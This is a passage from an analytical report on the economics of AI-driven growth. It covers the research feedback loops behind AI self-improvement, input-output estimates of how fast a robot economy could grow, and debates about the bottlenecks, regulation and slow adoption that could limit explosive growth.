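They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. They set the first response at 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third response is 6.5, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. To keep the process going, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, which requires each point to raise it by about 15%.

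The remaining unknown is how much each point adds. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Studies had not clearly shown by then that AI made engineers faster. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is real and came entirely with those 16 points, each point added about 9%. A gain of 1.4 to 2 times, as in METR's survey, would mean only 2 to 4% per point. The paper therefore judges the present feedback too weak to sustain itself.

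Feedback below the threshold can still speed up progress. At 9% a point, the product of the three responses is about 0.56. A gain from any other source then leads to a second gain 56% as large as the original, a third 31% as large, and so on. The total is about 2.3 times the original gain, although reaching it would take several rounds of improvement.

The conclusion also depends on the estimate of software progress. The calculation uses a threefold yearly gain, taken from earlier work on training language models. The same paper lists a newer estimate of tenfold a year for all software improvements. Changing only that figure lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which a gain of 9% a point would exceed, though the lower survey figures would still fall short. Some of the recent gains may depend on larger training runs, in which case they would shrink if computing power stopped growing.

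Company budgets offer another way to estimate the missing quantity. If companies spend their research money efficiently, the response of research effort to capability equals the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for the extent to which better models can replace additional copies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts that factor at 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 study. To reach the 15% threshold, running AI researchers would have to take up half of the research budget if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. No company has published this share.

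The paper nevertheless expects the feedback to strengthen. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so an average of 9% over the whole period may understate the latest gains. OpenAI has also increased the share of its research computing that goes to coding by AI a hundredfold, which suggests that it gets more from such coding than before. But this increase means that research effort is growing faster than the calculation assumes, so if software progress has not sped up to match, each unit of effort now achieves less.

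The speed-up could also be limited to certain kinds of work. Companies might train AI to optimise algorithms, where a computer can score every attempt, while its judgement improves slowly in work that is harder to score. Software efficiency would then grow faster and faster with little effect on what most customers can do with AI.

### Looking for a ceiling at low speeds

Measurements of this kind can rule out only very low ceilings on the speed-up. Suppose AI has quadrupled the amount of thinking that goes into research. Under the earlier formula, with equal weights on thinking and computing power, progress would be 1.8 times faster with a ceiling of about 6 and 2 times faster with no ceiling. No existing measurement is accurate enough to tell these apart. The results of 2026 could therefore fit both a forecast multiplier of 2,000 and a forecast maximum of 6.

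Comparing the speed-up of one activity with the speed-up of research as a whole is somewhat more informative. If coding has become eight times faster and research as a whole four times faster, Amdahl's law implies that coding originally took up about 86% of research time, and that infinitely fast coding would speed up research at most sevenfold. If research as a whole is only twice as fast, coding took up about 57% of the time and the maximum speed-up is about 2.3-fold. The limit therefore varies threefold depending on which estimate of the overall gain is right. Both limits apply only while AI speeds up coding alone, and they would rise once AI began to choose experiments well.

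A ceiling would show over time if AI kept getting faster at individual tasks while the pace of software progress levelled off. But companies keep adding chips and staff, which can hide a slowdown or make AI's contribution look larger than it is.

How companies allocate their chips may give an earlier sign. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and running their experiments. Moving chips to AI researchers makes sense while extra thinking is still useful, but near a ceiling the company would do better to move them back to experiments. OpenAI has so far been moving computing power towards AI labour, at least for coding. If the share going to AI labour stopped rising while models continued to improve, it would suggest that experiments had become the scarcer input.

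## How fast could factories and robots multiply without human labour?

More chips would ease the shortage of computing power for experiments, but making chips takes factories, and building factories takes steel, concrete and machines from other factories. Today, a country that builds factories much faster than its workforce grows soon runs short of people to run them. If robots and AI did all the work, factories could make the workers too, and growth would depend on how quickly equipment could produce more equipment. The von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is the fastest rate at which such an economy could keep growing if it reinvested everything it made.

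### Capital that makes more capital

The simplest version treats the economy as one big factory that makes copies of itself:

growth rate = (yearly output − materials used up − wear) / value of the capital

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) applies a version of this to American manufacturing. In 2022 the sector added $2.6 trillion to the value of the materials it bought, using physical capital worth $5.4 trillion (the paper's note prints both figures as billions). At that rate it could replace all its capital in about two years. Compounding would shorten the doubling time, since new machines start producing at once, and wear would lengthen it. If a tenth of the capital wore out each year, the growth rate would be 0.48 − 0.10 = 0.38 a year, and output would double in 1.8 years. The estimate leaves out human labour, which makes up about half the cost of producing capital.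 Davidson and Hadshar expect factories that run day and night to more than make up for this.

A single ratio leaves out how industries depend on each other. Suppose one machine can make a tonne of steel a year, and another can turn a tonne of steel into one new machine a year. Of 100 machines, 50 have to make steel while the other 50 build new machines. If ten wear out each year, the stock grows by 40, or 40%. If making steel took no machines, all 100 could build new ones and the stock would grow by 90%.

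### The calculation for 398 industries

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), did this calculation for the whole American economy. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) combines the government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s. He used them in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026).

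In a steadily growing economy with no consumption, the output of every industry has to satisfy

x = A·x + D·x + g·K·x

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. A·x is the materials the industries use up, D·x is the equipment that replaces what wears out, and K·x is the stock of equipment they need. The von Neumann rate is the growth rate g at which this equation has a solution with positive output in every industry. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

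The table shows Binder's yearly growth rates as he adds one obstacle after another. Under emergency use, all plants run day and night as in wartime, with pauses for maintenance. In the last column, they never pause. He expects a robot economy to fall between these two cases.

| Included in the calculation | Plants used as today | Emergency use | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
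| Robots and computing replace workers | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining and fuel need more equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

If the economy reinvests everything, output doubles in 1.2 years under emergency use and in 9 months with plants running every hour. If some output is consumed instead, the doubling times are 2.2 and 1.2 years. In these four cases, the economy would grow roughly 10 to 30 times as fast as the world economy does today, at 3% a year. The slowest of the four growth rates, 0.32, is equal to 38% growth over a full year, so all four pass the 30% a year that Open Philanthropy used as its threshold for "explosive growth". The rate of 0.23, for plants used as they are today, falls a little short.

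In an economy growing this fast, machinery would make up 17% of output instead of 1%, and construction almost 20% instead of 5%. The growth rate doesn't depend much on the choice of country. With coarser data and free labour, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose data are unreliable.

### Robots and computing

Binder assumes that a humanoid robot costs $30,000 and does as much work per hour as a person. Working nearly all the time, it would replace about four full-time workers, and if its work were worth $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. He also uses researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second. On that basis, a server with eight AI chips, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, could do the thinking work of about 130 people.

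These costs matter more than Binder's later summary suggests. In his results, a tenfold rise in the cost of both robots and chips lowers the growth rate under emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from about 11 months to 18. The summary says such a rise would not affect the growth rate significantly. Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing power needed to match the brain covers four orders of magnitude, so computing needs could be far more than ten times the central estimate. In the discussion under *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder agreed that a thousandfold higher cost could be a strong drag on growth, but he expected the cost to fall quickly.

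### Ores, oil and electricity

As an economy grows, it has to mine poorer deposits. Among the bulk metals, copper constrains growth the most. Copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the world's buildings and equipment would mean mining about as much again as in all of history. Binder estimates that each tonne would then need 1.4 times as much mining equipment as now, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of in separate grains of ore, and extracting them would take at least a hundred times as much energy. However, aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses, and mining is a small part of the economy. Poorer metal ores lower the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

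Oil is scarcer. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable supply, leaving roughly 1,500 billion barrels. Doubling the capital stock with present methods would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and a fivefold increase would take at least 2,500 billion, which is more than remains. Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly, because solar panels and batteries need more capital for each unit of energy. Binder's rate under emergency use, before delays, falls from 0.79 to 0.45 with solar power and four hours of battery storage, or to 0.50 with nuclear power. Both figures use the costs he expects for 2030. If delays reduced these rates by the same proportion as in the table, the economy would double in 1.6 to 1.8 years, rather than the headline figure of 1.2 years.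 A reader objected that four hours of storage can't make solar power reliable, and Binder agreed.

*On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues more generally that tightening thermodynamic limits rule out explosive growth, because greater efficiency leads people to use more and energy consumption keeps rising. But these limits apply mainly to an economy's size, not its growth rate. By the earlier estimate, solar power could raise energy use about 3,000-fold, which is 11 or 12 doublings. At one doubling a year, growth that needed proportionally more energy would have to end within about twelve years.

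### Waiting for factories

A half-built factory ties up steel and machines without producing anything. This costs little at today's interest rates, but in an economy that doubles every ten months, materials that wait two years could have multiplied more than fourfold elsewhere. Builders add materials gradually, so the average wait is about half the construction time. Binder assumes an average wait of six months for buildings, implying a year of construction, and one month for equipment. Most factories now take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days.

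If the average wait for buildings were two years, the growth rate under emergency use would be about 0.48 instead of 0.79, before allowing for more expensive ores and fuel. Delays slow growth considerably at these speeds but don't prevent it.

They matter more as equipment becomes more productive. In a one-sector economy where capital would grow at rate a without delays, a wait of τ years gives a growth rate g that solves

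g = a·e^(−g·τ)

If construction takes half a year, an economy with a = 1 grows at 0.70 a year. Making its equipment ten times as productive would raise growth less than fourfold, to about 2.7, and another tenfold improvement would only double that. Construction time therefore limits growth even when everything else gets faster, as the minimum length of a round of AI improvement does.

### How much would people consume?

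To allow for consumption, Binder uses a standard economic formula for the growth that people would choose if they valued both present and future consumption:

chosen growth rate = (λ − δ)/η

λ is the von Neumann rate after delays. The discount rate δ measures how much less people care about consumption a year later, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With δ at 0.1 and η at 1.5, a von Neumann rate of 0.95 gives growth of 0.57, as in the last row of the table.

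This result requires much more saving than today. Under emergency use, it means reinvesting about 54% of output after replacing worn-out equipment. Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If the owners of a robot economy reinvested only a fifth of its net output, the growth rate would fall from 0.59 to about 0.12, which is still about four times today's rate, and output would double every six years.

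Binder expects saving to rise because returns would be high and because companies and countries that consumed more would fall behind. At a growth rate of 0.8 a year, a country that reinvested everything would be more than twice as large after two years as one that started equal and reinvested half. Such competition makes high saving plausible, but the savings rate depends on people's decisions, which can't be predicted from the production data.

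### Starting from today's economy

The von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool makers. Binder modelled the transition with 71 industries, keeping people's consumption at or above its present level. Electricity production grows slowest of the important sectors in the model, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital. It would double in about four years and again in another two. Its growth would average 0.17 a year over the first four years, about six times today's rate.

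Repurposing existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, since much of today's capital is housing and most of the rest makes things people need. The number of robots would pass 20 million around the fourth year. The model assumes the owners of capital start investing for rapid growth immediately, which they probably wouldn't. But industry may already have shifted towards automation by the time AI can replace all workers.

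A slow start would delay growth relatively little, because a robot economy grows exponentially once it exists. In a simpler version of the model, investors set up a separate robot economy alongside the existing one. If they invest 13% of yearly output in it, total output doubles in about five years. If they invest only 0.1%, less than a hundredth as much, doubling takes about twelve years.

### Faster ways to produce

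The estimates so far assume that every industry keeps its 2017 methods, with robots replacing the workers. But companies chose those methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap, and in a robot economy the reverse would be true. Binder estimates that methods better suited to those conditions would raise the von Neumann rate to between 1 and 2 a year, so the economy would double every four to eight months. That is 33 to 67 times today's growth rate, assuming no output goes to consumption.

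He considers four changes that need no new technology. The most certain is to remove whatever exists only for human workers, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments. Companies could also manage every plant more like the best ones, though he counts only a third of the gap as closable. They could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years is wasteful if the economy doubles every year. Finally, they could use more labour and less equipment, as they did in the past.

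Historical data offer surprising support for the last of these. Binder calculated the von Neumann rate from older American tables and found that it had more than halved since 1947. Companies had replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but required more capital for each unit of output. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment suits a robot economy better than one with five workers and far more machinery.

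His highest estimates, up to 1.84 a year, come from letting each industry choose between methods from 1947 to 2017. They are less reliable because many products have changed too much to compare across the decades. He also didn't recalculate the effect of scarce resources for these methods.

### The energy needed to build a power supply

To look for an upper limit on growth with more advanced technology, Binder calculated how long a power system takes to produce as much energy as was used to make it. If a solar panel takes a year, an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than about 100% a year, however good its other machines are.

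Thermodynamics sets a minimum on the energy needed to turn raw ore into metal or oil into plastic. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum, so better processes can't reduce the energy much further. Using less material saves more energy. Today's solar panels contain a lot of glass and metal so that they can last 25 years. Binder designed a thin plastic film with a layer of light-absorbing crystals, which robots would roll out over the ground and replace after a year. Including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, this system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days.

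Factories also take energy to build, and materials take time to process and move. Allowing for both, Binder finds that energy production would take at least about ten days to a month to double. The version of the estimate that includes storage and long-distance transmission has a doubling time of 16 days, or growth about 500 times as fast as today's.

This limit applies only to energy production, and we can infer little from it about how fast a whole economy would grow. The design uses solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and its batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have tested it for only hundreds of hours. Even if the panels took five times the assumed energy to make, though, the energy supply could still double in months. Energy therefore doesn't hold growth near today's pace, but complicated machines might take much longer to make.

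### Robots that get cheaper

Davidson and Hadshar describe an industrial explosion in three stages. In the first stage, AI tells each human worker what to do next and organises factories better. They estimate this could raise physical output about tenfold, by making workers twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and by moving people out of office jobs. In the second stage, robots replace the workers. In the third, extremely small machines build things atom by atom.

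For the second stage, they estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One method uses the manufacturing ratio described above. The other starts with a robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. They lengthen those five months to one or two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, then shorten the estimate again because AI would make design and management cheap. Elsewhere in the note, they say the first doublings would take "a few years", partly because fast-selling products such as solar panels and smartphones have doubled about every two years.

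This agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him with suggesting the manufacturing method. Hanson reached a similar conclusion separately in 2001, using an ordinary growth model in which computers take over human jobs as computers get cheaper. In that model, growth speeds up tenfold or more, while wages can eventually fall as fast as the price of computers. That growth is much slower than the doubling every one or two weeks that Hanson got by extrapolating from past changes in growth.

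Binder keeps technology fixed, so his growth rate stays constant once the economy has the right mix of industries. Davidson and Hadshar expect the rate to rise, because in many industries costs fall as cumulative production grows. They estimate that robot production would have to double one to five times to halve the cost of making a robot. If a robot takes half as much to make, robots can multiply twice as fast.

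Davidson and Hadshar extend this trend from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots today to the hundred trillion that sunlight on Earth could power. In their middle estimate, robots end up doubling every few hours, and in their fastest, in less than a second, which is impossible. Much of the problem comes from starting with humanoid robots, which are still few. The world already has enormous numbers of factories, mines and power stations, so production of those can't grow a billionfold on Earth. If all capital grew 3,000-fold and its cost halved every three doublings, a doubling time of one year would shrink to about 25 days. They also warn that slower improvement in other equipment could hold robots back.

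### Living things and chip factories

Nature has much faster examples. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to build complicated machines, so Davidson and Hadshar look at animals with brains. The fruit flies mentioned earlier multiply quickly because each one matures in about a week and can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Rats need about six weeks. These animals show that a complicated physical system can sense its surroundings, move around and copy itself quickly, at least while food is plentiful.

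It is less clear whether an industrial economy could do the same. A fly grows from cells that each contain the machinery to make more cells, and it eats food that other organisms have already turned into useful molecules. Industry has to extract its materials from rock, and no factory contains everything needed to build another. Industry also has to carry electricity over long distances and run furnaces hot enough to make steel, which living things don't.

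Chip factories are probably the hardest case. They need extremely pure materials and specialised machines from many suppliers, and even a finished factory takes time to get most of its chips working. Measured in electricity, chips also need much more capital than metals do. According to Binder's figures, a present-day semiconductor plant takes about 235 days to use as much electricity, directly and through its materials, as went into building and equipping it, compared with 38 days for an aluminium plant. If chip factories had to double every few days, nearly all of the electricity would go into building them. Small machines can work faster than large ones, so future chip factories might become more like cells, but fruit flies are not evidence that anyone could design such factories.

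Commenting on Binder's first results, a reader argued that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle even to a one-year doubling time. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of a robot economy's capital, and that more could be ordered in advance if they took longer to make. Another reader suggested that factories for older kinds of chips would be easier to multiply than those that need the most advanced printing machines.

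An input that makes up a small share of total cost can still be a bottleneck, since an economy can't replace missing chips with extra concrete. Binder's data could also hide a bottleneck, because the tables of purchases cover 398 industries but the figures for capital cover only about 70, so each detailed industry gets the average for its larger group. If a chip factory needs far more equipment per dollar of output than a factory that assembles electronics, the model doesn't show the difference. Binder acknowledged that a larger sector might conceal a semiconductor bottleneck and that he hadn't examined the question in detail. The delays in chip production that slow AI development would also slow a robot economy, unless it could manage with older chips.

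### Who would buy the output?

Another reader asked who would be "buying a car every other day" if people stayed in control of the economy. In the fastest-growing economy, most buyers would be other factories, which would use steel and machines to make more steel and machines. Growth could continue without people consuming any of this output. But the owners would still need a reason to want the growth, since nobody benefits if factories only ever produce more factories.

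Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Meeting familiar wants could therefore take three or four doublings of output, or somewhat more if cheap production created new wants. After that, growth would depend on wants with no obvious limit. Readers suggested arms races and giant ideological projects as examples, but the first reader answered that these were special cases, not a normal continuation of today's economy. The objection is reasonable for later growth but gives little reason to expect slow growth at the start.

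### What if some work still needs people?

All of these growth rates rest on the assumption that machines can do every job needed to produce more machines. Binder argues that AI able to do any job a person can do remotely could also control a robot. He doesn't think the machinery is the main difficulty, because people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s. Those arms show that a well-controlled machine can do skilled work, though not necessarily as quickly or cheaply as a person. If robots worked at a quarter of human speed, a robot economy would need four times as many. Under emergency use, it would still grow faster than the 0.46 a year in Binder's test of tenfold costs, provided computing needs did not rise more than tenfold.

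Standard growth models also predict accelerating growth after full automation, because output would again feed back into every input. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* cautions that other bottlenecks may have helped set today's growth rates, in which case automating labour would raise growth less than the models predict. Binder's tables show some of these bottlenecks, such as slow construction, but can't show any that would appear only in an economy without workers.

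Binder allows for a few tasks that machines can't do. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. At a doubling every 1.2 years, that would take about five years. If people had to do one task in five, labour would run short after a fivefold increase, in less than three years. The limit would come sooner if many people couldn't learn the remaining tasks or didn't want to do them. If only a quarter of workers were willing and able to do the one task in twenty, production could grow only fivefold, not 20-fold. Once labour ran short, output could grow only as fast as the remaining workers became more productive or machines took over their tasks.

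## What slows the spread of AI through the rest of the economy?

Most products need many kinds of work, and a few slow tasks can delay the rest. Economists call these tasks weak links. *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) explains that an early model of weak links is named after the O-ring, the seal that failed when the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986.

A product might need 20 tasks in fixed amounts, each costing 5% of the total. If AI does one of them instantly and for free, the company can spread the savings over the other 19 and raise output by 1/19, or about 5%, which is the most that automating that task can add.

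In practice, more of one task can often make up for a little less of another. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a formula for this case:

output after / output before = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here, s is the cost share of the tasks that become infinitely productive, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table gives the resulting increase in output. For the last row, Jones and Tonetti assume that half of all pay, or a third of GDP, goes to work that someone could do at a computer.

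| Tasks that become infinitely productive | Share of cost | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| One task in 20 | 5% | 2% | 5% | 17% |
| All work at a computer | 33% | 19% | 50% | 240% |

The formula assumes that the people and equipment freed by AI don't move to the remaining work. If they could do that work equally well, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). For AI that does all work at a computer, with σ at 0.5, this would raise the gain from 50% to 125%. Much of the benefit therefore depends on how easily people can change jobs.

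Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for σ, at the low end of published estimates for labour and capital. In support, they point out that a computer chip has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from 4.3% in the late 1990s to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it. The falling share is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it doesn't show how far below.

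### Seventy years of automation

To find out how much past growth came from automation, Jones and Tonetti needed a history of which tasks machines had taken over. They asked Deep Research, an AI research tool from OpenAI, to list essential tasks in several industries and in the American private sector as a whole, and to estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. By this measurement, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", machines did about a third of private-sector tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

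In Jones and Tonetti's model, replacing a worker with a machine adds nothing to productivity at first, because a company switches as soon as the machine's cost falls to the worker's. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster.

They then calculated that private-sector productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have been at least 87% lower if machines had kept improving but had not taken over any more tasks. The work machines already did would have become so cheap that further improvement hardly mattered, while the tasks left to people would have held back overall productivity.

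The 87% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. It drops to 57% with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134% with σ at 0.5, which means productivity would have fallen. If Deep Research overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' estimated advantage over people almost disappears. The calculation also assumes that engineers would have improved machines just as quickly without new uses for them. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its authors plan to repeat the measurement many times.

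Their projections extend this history in two ways. If machines keep improving at the rate of the whole private sector, economic growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than without any acceleration. If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

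The faster projection starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate, so the economy is not on that path now. Neither projection uses data on how fast AI improves. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti with the more explosive model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues. But the computer-industry projection gives much the same result as the more explosive model, so the disagreement is mostly about how fast machines will take over new tasks.

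### Does every task matter?

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, so if 3% of tasks always needed people, growth in their model would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at those tasks. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, distinguishes bottleneck work, which growth needs to continue unhindered, from supplementary work. If live concerts are supplementary, for example, a shortage of musicians limits the number of concerts but doesn't stop the rest of the economy from growing.

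Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. In this scenario, as computing power grows, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, which is the work growth depends on, such as reducing risks to human survival. It may leave some supplementary work to people. Growth then follows the supply of computing power. Wages settle at the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work may never be automated because growth doesn't depend on it.

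These results describe the long run and give no dates. They also assume AI can do every bottleneck task. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes that assumption, because physical skills such as handling objects may need far more computing than reasoning does. In his example, the thinking work is automated after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92. But he assumes computing power grows by only 22% a year. If it more than tripled each year, as the supply of AI chips recently has, the thinking work would be automated after about 2 years and the physical work after about 15.

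### Nine objections to explosive growth

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine reasons world output might not grow by 30% a year even if AI could do most or all human work. They rate each one as "unlikely" (a 10 to 33% chance) or "very unlikely" (1 to 10%) to prevent growth that fast.

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation restricts AI | 10–33% | The gains would be enormous, and training AI keeps getting cheaper |
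| Land, energy or equipment runs short | 10–33% | Land and energy use could grow at least a hundredfold |
| Automation takes many decades | 10–33% | It would probably take 40 years at most |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past estimates of output show little consistent bias |
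| Research becomes too hard | 1–10% | More AI workers could raise output even without new technology |
| People prefer human providers | 1–10% | Output could still rise many times over |
| Earlier inventions didn't speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace workers in general |
| Physics limits output | 1–10% | The limits are too far away |

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that physical limits would allow computers on Earth to run the equivalent of 10¹⁷ workers, about ten million times the world's population. Even if each of these workers used as much energy as a person does today, Earth could support a thousand to ten thousand times as many workers as it does now. They conclude that physics is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth this century. Physical limits could still end such growth within a few decades.

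The argument about slow automation depends on how long the transition takes. If automation eventually raised output 10,000-fold, and the increase were spread evenly, growth would be about 12% a year over 80 years, or 30% a year over 35 years, which is their threshold. They expect growth to be uneven, with the largest gains coming when AI takes over the last few tasks.

Their argument about human preferences is less convincing. They calculate that if people insisted on human providers for a quarter of tasks and σ were only a third, output could still rise eightfold. Spread over ten years, that is 23% a year, which falls short of explosive growth unless much of the increase comes at once. When discussing unreliable AI, they accept that the same two values could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

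Each of the nine objections is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that at least one does could still be large. If they were independent, the chance that none of them prevented it would be between 9% and 57%, or about 24% using the middle of each objection's range. Erdil and Besiroglu instead rate explosive growth "about as likely as not", or 33 to 66%. They argue that the objections tend to be correlated, because AI good enough to overcome one bottleneck would probably help overcome others. This is plausible for shortages and hard research, but governments could respond to more capable AI with stricter regulation.

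In *The Great Inflection?* (Asterisk magazine, 2023), Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy debated whether AI would cause explosive growth, which they defined as growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate, lasting a decade or more. Assuming AI that could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10 to 20%.

Clancy based much of his case on a simple model of invention. Each year, machines take over 1% of the tasks and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks, but new ideas also become 1% harder to find. The two effects cancel out, and the economy keeps growing at 2%. In this model, growth explodes only if automation speeds up greatly or becomes complete. Besiroglu expected both, because companies can expand computing power much faster than a population grows.

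Clancy also expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to slow automation down, none of them decisive on its own. An industry without bottlenecks might progress explosively, but its products would become cheap and soon make up little of GDP. Besiroglu thought investors would concentrate on whichever bottlenecks remained, because removing those would be most profitable. Clancy replied that companies have always had this incentive, yet growth has stayed near 2% for more than a century.

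### Trials, permits and signatures

Some of Clancy's bottlenecks are natural. Crops need time to grow, and researchers testing a treatment have to wait for the disease to progress. Others are legal requirements, such as clinical trials for new drugs, planning permission and environmental assessments for new buildings, and licences for doctors, lawyers and plumbers.

Limited capacity can restrict how much AI adds to growth, while a long wait only delays it. If testing a drug takes seven years and companies start ten times as many trials, patients wait seven years and then get up to ten times as many new drugs. But if hospitals can recruit only enough patients for today's number of trials, extra ideas for drugs achieve little, however long people wait. Cowen (2025) describes this kind of limit in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, arguing that if AI produced good drug ideas ten times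 as fast, the American drug regulator's rate of approval would determine how fast new drugs arrived.

Governments can increase review capacity by hiring more reviewers or letting AI help them. Waiting times are harder to shorten. Besiroglu suggested that researchers could run many experiments at once, design each one better, and replace some with simulations. For example, a company could launch dozens of rocket designs at the same time instead of launching one and learning from its failure. Clancy considered these ideas speculative, and they are least convincing for medicine, where it takes five years to observe a drug's effects over five years.

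Legal responsibility adds another step, because a person may have to check and sign the AI's work. If an engineer needs seven hours to write a safety report and one to check and sign it, an AI that writes it instantly can make the engineer at most eight times as productive. If checking takes three hours because the engineer didn't write the report, the limit falls to less than three times. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) includes the costs of checking, liability and fitting AI into existing work in its model of the economy as a gap between what AI can do and what it actually replaces, but it assumes the size of that gap rather than measuring it.

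Organisations also take time to change their habits. Staff may dislike AI, and managers may not know which jobs to give it. Cowen notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and that new technologies have usually spread more slowly than even well-informed observers expected. He thinks AI will spread faster than electricity did.

Economic models usually represent only some of these delays. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which anyone can run online, simulates how investment in AI leads to automation, economic growth and further investment. It includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly, for both computing power and other equipment. If doubling the number of data centres within a year costs much more than doing it over five years, investors have a reason to build more gradually. Users can change these costs to see how growth responds, and can choose whether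 workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining tasks or stop working.

Adjustment costs reflect how hard it is to build things quickly, and a large enough investment can overcome them. But more spending on equipment can't overcome a law that requires a person to make a certain decision, because the law reduces the share of tasks that AI can take over.

### Cowen's case and the pressure of competition

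Cowen is optimistic about the technology itself but guesses that AI will add only half a percentage point a year to economic growth. After 30 years, that would make people about 16% richer than they would otherwise be.

One of his reasons is that slow industries make up a growing share of the economy. Government, education and other subsidised services already account for much of it, and he doesn't expect them to adopt AI quickly or use it well. The arithmetic partly supports him. If half of spending went to industries growing at 20% a year and half to industries growing at 1%, total growth would be 10.5%. If the fast industries' share of spending fell to a tenth because their products had become so cheap, it would be 2.9%.

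Cowen also expects people to limit what AI can achieve wherever they work with it, because most of them would gain little from a model cleverer than they can appreciate. Prices in financial markets don't imply a rapid transformation, and American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, through wars and several technological revolutions. Cowen admits that he can't fully explain why growth has been so steady. Without an explanation, it is hard to know whether it would stay steady with AI that could replace workers in general, which no earlier technology could do.

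The main reply is that the gains from removing delays grow as AI improves. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI could raise output by several orders of magnitude, which would give companies and governments strong reasons to lift restrictions or get around them. Military rivalry would add to the pressure. They cite as a precedent England's attempts to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers took both abroad from the 1780s, and England had given up the bans by the 1840s.

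The English bans failed to stop a technology from spreading to other countries, but that is weaker evidence about rules that limit how people use a technology at home. Competition is most effective at reducing delays that a rival can avoid, such as those caused by slow management or an outdated way of organising work. It does less to reduce delays from a licence or safety trial that every company in the country must go through, and established companies may even defend such rules because they keep newcomers out. The pressure then has to come from other countries, which may take much longer.

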